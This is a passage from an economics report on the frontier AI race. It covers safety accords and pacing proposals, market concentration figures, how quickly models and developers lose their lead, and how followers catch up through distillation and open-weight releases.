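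These results seem to favour mergers, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances. Sharing discoveries would also weaken the race. If every lab in Gan's model published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

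### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page agreement calls for four layers of control at each company: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of later laws.

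The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model every lab still gains as much as before by going faster. Its audits could lead labs to spend more on safety. If labs raised the safety share of compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but they would also raise the share they put into capability research from half to three-quarters. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The accord does not require companies to publish the audits, so it does little to help rivals see what a company is developing.

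Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, Basu reports, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

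### Proposals to limit speed

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter, first published in July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

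This plan would bind every American developer, and its evaluators could reduce the advantage of hidden progress. Both features should help, according to the models. The waiting period looks short given Gan's figures, which put the chance of catastrophe at 47% even after a full year's delay, but the waits would add up over several generations of AI models. An American law would not bind the foreign competitors Amodei mentioned at Davos.

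On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text and is closely related to the loss in scaling laws. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes a similar idea, pacing, in which capability may advance only as fast as safety.

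Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

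If Kaplan is right, a lab could technically comply with the limit and still move ahead. Its rivals would then be unable to tell whether it was keeping the agreement, the same problem they face with unreleased models.

### Objections to pacing

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes companies bending regulation to their own benefit, usually at the expense of competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar earlier criticisms from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

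The economics partly supports this charge. The common rule in Gan's model maximises the labs' joint profit, as a cartel would. The calculation leaves out customers who would have to wait longer for better models, and people outside the industry who would suffer in a catastrophe. A company can sincerely fear the danger and still profit from a rule that keeps its rivals from overtaking it. Whether such rules would also keep out new firms depends on the rules' details, which the section on what governments can change covers.

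Sacks's charge is weaker as an argument that the danger is not real. In all of these models, firms have a selfish reason to want a common limit, and that reason grows stronger as the danger increases. One would therefore expect to find self-interest behind a useful agreement as well as a harmful one.

A more basic objection is that the assumed danger is too high. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5–10%, although the surveys did not ask about a period of such rapid progress. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, labs in the model do not settle on putting half their compute into capability research, however strong the contest is.

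In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is low enough, both firms prefer to race, and an agreement to slow down would leave both worse off. Executives who say they would slow down if others did must therefore either believe the danger is higher than that or find it easy to say so while nobody can offer them an enforceable agreement.

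## How concentrated AI is, and how long a lead lasts

The five AI developers that signed the White House Accord are probably also the five with the most compute. An agreement among so few firms can cover much of the industry, but only while those firms remain the leaders. Even a market with very few firms can change leaders every few months, and some parts of the AI market come close to that.

### Measuring concentration

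Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

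The five developers' compute can illustrate the index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each was using at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The table gives the index twice, first as if the five were the whole market and then with the world's AI compute as the market.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Squared | Share of the world | Squared |
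|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 | 38% | about 325 |

Measured only against each other, the five are as concentrated as four or five equal firms would be, which is above the US threshold. Measured by their shares of all AI compute, they add only about 325 to the index. The true world figure is higher because other users, some of them large, hold the remaining 62%. That remainder includes smaller developers, open-weight models, image generators and the systems that choose what people see on social media. A regulator asking who can build a frontier model would want something like the narrower market, with the leading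 Chinese developers added. The wider market suits the question of who can obtain AI chips at all.

The world total of 16 million H100 equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which concluded in May that the five developers probably used less than half of it. That conclusion is tentative because it assumes that chips begin running about three months after they are sold. If they take six months, the world total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to 51%.

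Their share is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and kept growing faster by that margin, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, since the industry's spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year. Developers also rent capacity to one another. In 2026 xAI agreed to let Anthropic use all of one data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

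### From chip factories to chatbots

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for many steps of the AI supply chain and found that the steps furthest from the customer are the most concentrated. The table combines some of those results with figures for AI chips and start-ups' revenue. "At least" marks a minimum calculated from only the largest firms' shares.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI |
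|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging of AI chips | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, 57% | 4,174 |
| Revenue of 34 AI start-ups | Anthropic and OpenAI, 89% | at least 3,960 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter | Largest firm, 19% | 1,149 |

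TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures chips that other firms design. Nearly every current AI chip needs packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. A developer that avoids Nvidia by using Google's or Amazon's chips therefore probably still depends on TSMC.

The 86% figure is an analysts' estimate of Nvidia's share of the AI chip supply. Nvidia's chips provide just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's data, which would make the index at least 3,600. Chips that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds probably account for much of the difference, because market surveys can easily miss chips that a company does not sell to others.

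A high concentration score does not prove that a supplier overcharges. Akimitsu cites several economists who warn against inferring market power directly from concentration, since efficient firms also win large shares. The danger at these layers is partly that supply could be interrupted. If TSMC's packaging plants stopped, offering a higher price would not create another supplier that month.

The figure for start-ups comes from The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. In May 2026 the 34 start-ups had combined annualized revenue of about $80 billion, up 112% in six months, and the two leaders' share had risen by 4.5 percentage points. Digital Today notes that the survey left out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, and cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. The 89% is therefore a share of start-up revenue, not of the whole AI market,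 where Google is one of the two leaders' closest competitors. Both leaders also share revenue with cloud partners. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% until 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

### One marketplace, two answers

The index for a single marketplace can be three times as high by one measure as by another. Akimitsu's score of 1,149 for OpenRouter is based on tokens on one day in July 2026. Zhang and colleagues used revenue from the same marketplace, averaged over a quarter that ended in the spring, and found an index of about 3,500. Prices probably account for most of the gap, though the dates also differ a little.

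Chinese open-weight models supplied about 66% of OpenRouter's tokens in July. If they cost a tenth as much per token as the other models there, they would bring in only 16% of the revenue. Token counts are better for measuring whose models people use, but who can pay for the next training run is better measured by revenue.

Narrower markets usually look more concentrated. Demirer and colleagues calculated the concentration index for each type of use on OpenRouter in 2025. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored close to 8,000. The score for all uses together was much lower because different developers lead in different uses.

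Grouping developers by country makes the market look more concentrated. In Akimitsu's count of frontier models released in 2025, the index is around 490 for individual developers but above 4,000 for countries, because Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. A market can therefore look competitive to a customer choosing a supplier and highly concentrated to a government worried about depending on foreign technology.

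Business spending on language models shows why concentration and turnover need separate measures. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's share of large organisations' spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The sum of the three squared shares, a measure of concentration, rose only from 2,693 to 2,770, even though OpenAI lost almost half its share. These figures match those of Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so they deserve some caution.

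Estimates for the whole language model market show a decline in concentration. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper classes the 2026 market as moderately concentrated, but the index is still above the current US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

### Who has led since GPT-4

By November 2024, sixteen developers had overtaken GPT-4. Demirer and colleagues tracked which available model scored highest on an index of eight tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each led briefly, and then OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, brought a jump about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. After that, the lead changed more often and by smaller margins.

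Customers on OpenRouter switched between companies almost as quickly. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at half in early 2025, and Google's was just over 40% by the middle of the year. In late August xAI released a cheap programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, and took the top position. The ten most popular models of December 2025, none of which existed in February, accounted for about 60% of use.

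The lead was again more stable when measured by revenue. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, although first place changed hands eleven times. Its share of revenue ranged from a third to two-thirds. Anthropic's models were relatively expensive, so it could lose the lead in tokens and still earn the most.

OpenAI earned far more than Anthropic until 2026. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing about 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and projected that the two would be equal in August 2026. Anthropic caught up slightly sooner, with higher sales than OpenAI in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cited a company filing that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about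 $81 billion by the end of October.

The size of Anthropic's lead is less certain. Parekh's newsletter post from late November, *AI* (2026), puts OpenAI's revenue at about $70 billion, whereas Mills reported that it was $50 billion in October, some $20 billion below earlier reports. The companies also treat cloud sales differently, which makes Anthropic's lead look larger. Parekh reports the same capability score for each company's best model.

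Google's position is harder to judge. In December 2025 its models led in just over half of OpenRouter's usage categories, and its AI laboratory probably had nearly as much compute as OpenAI. But in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it behind both rivals in programming agents, which were then bringing in most of the new revenue. At the end of 2026, therefore, two firms of roughly equal ability led the market, and Google had the means to catch them.

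### Prices and open models

Changes of leader have come with steep falls in price. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But the average price customers paid barely changed during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2–4 per million output tokens, because customers used the savings to move to better models.

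Few of them moved to the highest-scoring models. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the test index, but nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Willingness to pay also varied. Customers who used AI to improve websites' search rankings paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those who used it for translation paid $0.17.

Open-weight models compete hardest for customers who do not need the best model, and they are priced about 90% below closed models with similar scores. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open-weight models' share of use was consistently below 30% in 2025, but the weekly data in the same paper show it rising from 25% in January to 45% in August, before popular closed models from xAI brought it back to 25% in December. By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models alone accounted for two-thirds of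 OpenRouter's tokens. The next section covers how close open-weight models are to the frontier in capability.

### How fast a model loses its customers

Zhang and colleagues (December 2026) aimed to measure how long a model keeps earning money. A trained model gives the same answers two years after its release as on the first day, so if its share of the market falls, the cause must be competing products.

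The weekly sales figures for OpenRouter come from 437 old copies of its web pages in the Internet Archive and, for more recent weeks, from the company's own data service. Prices and test scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation. The dataset covers 358 versions of models from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A "version" is one fixed set of parameters, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet count separately. Revenue is the number of tokens multiplied by the list price.

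Each version's share of all revenue on the marketplace was measured starting four weeks after its first sales, to allow for the launch. A version counted as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of those on sale when it appeared. The typical frontier version lost half its starting share within twelve weeks and three-quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4% of that share left.

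The decline was much slower in some uses than in others. The table shows how long a frontier version's share of the tokens in each use took to halve.

| Use | Time to lose half |
|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 14 weeks |
| Finance | 19 weeks |
| Legal work | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 29 weeks |
| Trivia | 37 weeks |
| Translation | No decline |

Programming makes up half of the classified tokens, so it dominates the average. Someone whose program fails when the model makes a mistake has a strong reason to switch to a better model. For translation, an older model may already be good enough.

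Because OpenRouter's sales were growing quickly, a version could lose share without losing much revenue. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the typical one earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter's sales grew faster than the big developers' revenue. If they had grown only as fast as that revenue, the typical version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%.

### Where the customers went

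Comparable rivals were released so often that comparing the weeks after a release with quieter weeks cannot show whether rivals caused the decline. A leading model faced between 48 and 74 such releases over its life. Its share fell by about 23% in the month after a release and by 21% in the few months with no release nearby.

Zhang and colleagues instead used a demand model in which a version's share equals its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on sale. A version whose price and parameters stay the same should keep the same appeal, so its share falls only when the total grows. They measured that growth using versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed. If the combined share of that group falls from 10% to 9%, for example, total appeal must have grown by about 11%. They then divided this growth among the products that had gained.

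Newer versions from other developers accounted for 84% of the average frontier version's loss over a year, and price changes for almost none of it. The share of the loss due to rivals stays between 76% and 90% with minimum ages from 12 to 45 weeks, but drops to 53% with a minimum of a year. The estimate also comes from only 28 versions, all of which were still on sale a year after release. Rivals are very likely the main cause of the loss, but exactly how much of it they caused is uncertain.

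The same demand model predicts the speed of the decline:

rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's own market share, and g is how much rivals improve in a year. Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74 and g at 1.03 standard deviations of capability. For a version with 1.6% of the market, the formula gives a rate of 2.78, or a 94% loss in a year. They measured a loss of about 92%. The formula also worked for most individual uses, with translation the clear exception.

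### Customers who can switch easily

OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, so they are the most likely to abandon one. The marketplace was also small when economists began to study it. Fradkin estimated its sales in April 2025 at just over $200,000 a day, or about $73 million a year, when OpenAI and Anthropic together already had billions of dollars in revenue.

Fradkin also found that popular applications used several models at once. Two programming tools, Cline and Roo Code, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also made substantial use of DeepSeek. The chat service Shapes Inc. mainly used cheap models from Google and Meta. These figures combine the choices of everyone who uses an application, so an application could show a mix of models even if each person used only one. Many customers do seem to stay with one model, since Demirer and colleagues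 found that most firms in their data kept over 90% of their use on a single model.

Applications can still change models quickly. Zhang and colleagues followed 277 applications and found that a new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace. Older versions lost share within applications almost as fast as they did across the whole marketplace, so the decline did not come from old applications losing business to new ones.

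Large companies with negotiated contracts are missing from this data, and they switch more slowly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of business teams changed their model supplier in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier. Companies tended to add a second supplier and keep the first. Anthropic could still overtake OpenAI among these customers because total spending was growing fast, and a supplier can win most of the new spending without taking over many existing contracts.

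The data also omit consumer products such as ChatGPT, but that may not make the decline look faster than it is. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT's default model, most people switch to the new one that day, so the old model loses them but OpenAI doesn't. Twelve weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for a model whose customers can easily leave, but a poor estimate of how long a company keeps its customers.

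### How long a developer stays ahead

A developer's lead lasts much longer than the sales of any one model. The company uses the data, methods and staff that produced one model to build the next, so it can keep advancing even as each model becomes obsolete.

To measure how long a lead lasts, Zhang and colleagues looked for months in which a release moved its developer forward by at least 0.15 standard deviations relative to the average of the five leading developers. They found 47 such jumps among 22 developers. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Their preferred estimates imply that a developer loses 39–50% of its lead each year, while a single version loses 96% of its share.

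This estimate is much less precise than the one for versions. The 90% interval for the main calculation runs from a 16% to a 76% loss per year. The revenue gain after a jump did not measurably decline within a year, but that result is also imprecise.

Leaders kept their lead by releasing new models often. Anthropic produced 8 of the 30 frontier versions that appeared in the main part of the sample, and its releases typically came a week after a rival's. By the formula above, a developer with 27% of the market would lose 87% of its share in a year if it stopped releasing models. No leading developer has done this, so the figure is only a prediction.

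The short life of each version also makes it hard to recover the cost of developing it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a training run costing between $100 million and $1 billion would pay for itself only if the model reached annualized revenue of roughly $300 million to $3 billion within a month of launch. If 60% of revenue is left after the cost of serving customers, the median of the ten closed models for which they had rough cost estimates earned 2.6 times the cost of its final training run, with a range of 0.1 to 28 times. But in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute as the estimated cost of the final runs behind that year's releases. Developers can still justify the investment because they often build several versions from one pre-trained model and use what they learn to develop the next.

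### Whether the race spends too much

Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of what developers spend on new versions goes to replacing ones that competitors have made obsolete. Contest theory gives a reason to think this spending is wasteful. In Tullock's model, when two equal firms raise their spending by the same amount, their chances of winning don't change, so the extra money achieves nothing.

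Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that developers invest too little. In their argument, a developer that improves its model gains partly by taking profit from rivals (business stealing), which doesn't benefit society. Customers also pay for only part of the improvement's value, and the rest is a gain to society that the developer doesn't receive. Developers invest too much if the profit taken from rivals is larger than the benefit customers don't pay for, and too little if it is smaller.

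If developers set the most profitable prices that the demand model allows, the ratio of stolen profit to unpaid benefit is

ratio = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

where s is the developer's own share and s₀ is the share of free and other models that earn no profit in the calculation. With s at 0.27 and s₀ at 0.19, the ratio is 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. An improvement that gives customers $100 of unpaid benefit therefore takes $74 of profit from rivals. On these figures, a small improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the developer.

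Under this pricing rule, the ratio is below one whenever anybody uses the free models. The conclusion that developers invest too little therefore follows from the assumptions, and the data determine only the size of the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues also tried observed profit margins and a range of estimates of how customers respond to prices, which gave ratios between 0.15 and 0.89. But they had no experiment with random price changes, and their estimates of customers' response to prices differ by a factor of three.

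Zhang and colleagues' model differs from contest theory mostly in whether spending creates anything. In Tullock's contest, the prize is the same size however much the firms spend, as with a government licence that somebody will receive anyway. In Zhang and colleagues' model, more spending produces a better product, which benefits every customer who uses it. AI has some features of both models. A better AI model for programming helps people who write software, but when two companies spend heavily to reach the same capability a week apart, customers gain little more than they would have from one company alone.

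Zhang and colleagues' comparison does not capture that duplication well, because it takes the number of developers as given. It can show whether one developer should improve its model slightly more, but not whether six companies should each pay for similar experiments. Society might do better with fewer developers that each invested more. In that case, the race would be wasteful and still produce too little capability.

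The calculation also assumes that rivals do not respond. To test this assumption, the researchers simulated two identical developers that decide each month whether to release a new version. When a release cost 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each developer released four versions a year. A planner who counted customers' benefits would have chosen six to twelve, and a cartel would have chosen three. In this simulation, the research frontier advances on its own and the developers pay only to release what is available. The simulation can therefore test whether they release too rarely, but not whether they spend too much on research.

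The calculation also leaves out the shared danger that is central to Gan, Fudenberg and Koh's models. The difference is only 17%, so if each improvement also imposed expected harm on other people worth more than that share of the developer's gain, the same method would show that developers invest too much.

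## How followers catch up

Zhang and colleagues estimate that developers lose much of a capability lead within a year. Many of the companies that catch up have far less money than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If a new technique helps every developer equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold, so to keep up, followers need something that helps them more than it helps the leaders.

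### Published ideas and departing staff

Anyone can use a method that a laboratory publishes. Even if the laboratory publishes nothing, a successful product shows competitors that something is possible, and they then try to do it themselves. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, in some cases with several times less training compute.

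Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as some did when they left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI. But leading firms can outbid most followers. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model.

Leaders copy followers too. DeepSeek published GRPO, a training method that scores each of a model's answers against the average for a group of answers to the same question. The method doesn't need a second network to judge the answers, and developers with far more chips can also use it. Copying an idea also takes time, because the follower has to work out the missing details and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run. Epoch AI doubts that published ideas and new staff can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

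### Cheaper training

Matching an existing model gets cheaper every year as algorithms and chips improve. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower. The follower increases its compute g-fold each year, and the compute needed to match a fixed level of capability falls a-fold each year. The follower will match the leader's current model after

lag in years = log R / log(a × g)

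With a tenfold gap and compute that grows fourfold a year, the lag is 11 months if algorithms improve threefold a year and 7.5 months if they improve tenfold. It is five months if they improve 60-fold a year, which is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate for catching up.

At least one follower seems to have cut compute faster than any of these rates. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, close to the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's compute estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much training compute. If the two models are treated as equally capable, the compute needed to reach that level fell more than 100-fold a year, faster than even the 60-fold estimate. One pair of models is weak evidence, but followers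 probably benefit from the leaders' models as well as from better methods.

Followers' models also need less hardware to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In the original technique, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only text, so a competitor has to train on that instead. The competitor sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers and fine-tunes its own model on them.

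DeepSeek openly used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The table shows scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA). R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the table counts the active ones.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
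| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25% it would get by guessing. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much ability had transferred.

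Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas pre-training a large model takes trillions. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. It guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs across a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning in many settings. Distillation mainly helps a follower approach the model it copies, so the follower needs new ideas or more compute to move ahead.

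### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model's scores were close to those of OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

Much of the excitement was about a reported training cost of $5.6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it used to build R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It later estimated the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, using the same assumed rental price.

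The V3 report stated that its figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of serving users, and it was based on an assumed rental price rather than what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs made up roughly 10–23% of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent about $25–60 million on R&D compute in total. That is several times the V3 figure but far less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024.

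Comparing individual models gives a less dramatic result. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and in that time algorithmic progress of three- to tenfold a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of about two to four. DeepSeek did perhaps three to five times better than that trend, which is impressive but does not suggest that compute had stopped mattering.

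R1 also followed a path that OpenAI had already shown to work. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts R1's release 130 days behind the closed frontier, counting from OpenAI's preview version of o1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts V3, released only a few weeks before R1, almost ten months behind. DeepSeek closed much of the gap by adding reasoning to a model it already had. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes this as a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead and others reverse-engineer the advance. It also reports that R1 saw little economically valuable use.

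### The gap at the end of 2026

The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka found that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Lee and Barry for Epoch AI in October, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of tasks that models can complete, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks.

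| Test | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | LessWrong post | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | LessWrong post | 8–10 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | AISI | up to 7 months |
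| Cybersecurity index | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

Some of the variation comes from the tests. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, but they can't so easily tune them to questions they have never seen. Long tasks are also harder to fake than short ones, because a model has to plan and recover from mistakes. But AISI considers its result for long attacks weaker evidence because it comes from a small number of simulations.

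The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. An average over several months includes this later growth, which a release-day figure leaves out.

A follower only a few months behind can also be much less capable if the leaders have recently made a large advance. AISI found that on short tasks GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was roughly equal to closed models from February, but two closed models had made unusually large advances in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

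All of these estimates count from a closed model's public release, although its developer may have been using it for some time. If the leader had its model for three months before release and the follower published immediately, a public gap of three months would mean an actual gap of six. Followers also test models privately, so the correction depends on which side waits longer. Leaders probably do, since they have more to gain from using an advanced model in their own research.

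### Why a company gives its model away

An open-weight release saves followers the most work, because they can start from a finished model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 adaptations of Qwen models published on the sharing site Hugging Face. Developers cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it, so they need a good reason to publish one.

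Xu and colleagues study a developer that sells a model to a company, which adapts it for an application. In the second of two periods, a rival offers another model. Openness, which ranges from good documentation to downloadable parameters, makes the first model easier to adapt but also helps the company switch to the rival's. By using the first model, the company learns its strengths and weaknesses, which makes staying with it easier. The developer chooses its fee and how open to be.

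| How much experience ties the customer | Strategy | Fee | Openness | Customer in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Harvest | High | Full | Leaves |
| More | Defend | High | Restricted | Stays |
| A great deal | Dominate | Low | Greater, but partial | Stays |

When experience matters little, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer opens its model fully and earns what it can before the customer leaves. When experience matters more, restricting openness becomes worthwhile. Suppose full openness would save the customer $6 million in adapting the rival's model, while experience would save it $3 million if it stayed. If nothing else differs, the developer can disclose only about half as much as under full openness before the customer leaves, or three-quarters if experience is worth $4.5 million. When experience matters even more, a low fee encourages the customer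 to use the model heavily and gain experience, so the developer can disclose more without losing the customer.

In the model, forcing a developer to be fully open can backfire. A developer that had been charging a low fee to build loyalty may no longer be able to keep its customers, so it raises the fee while it still has them. Customers may then adapt the developer's AI model less, even though adapting it has become easier. Xu and colleagues call the resulting loss of welfare an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if customers can apply their experience with one developer's model to a rival's. OpenRouter applications often add a new model within a week, so at least some experience seems to transfer.

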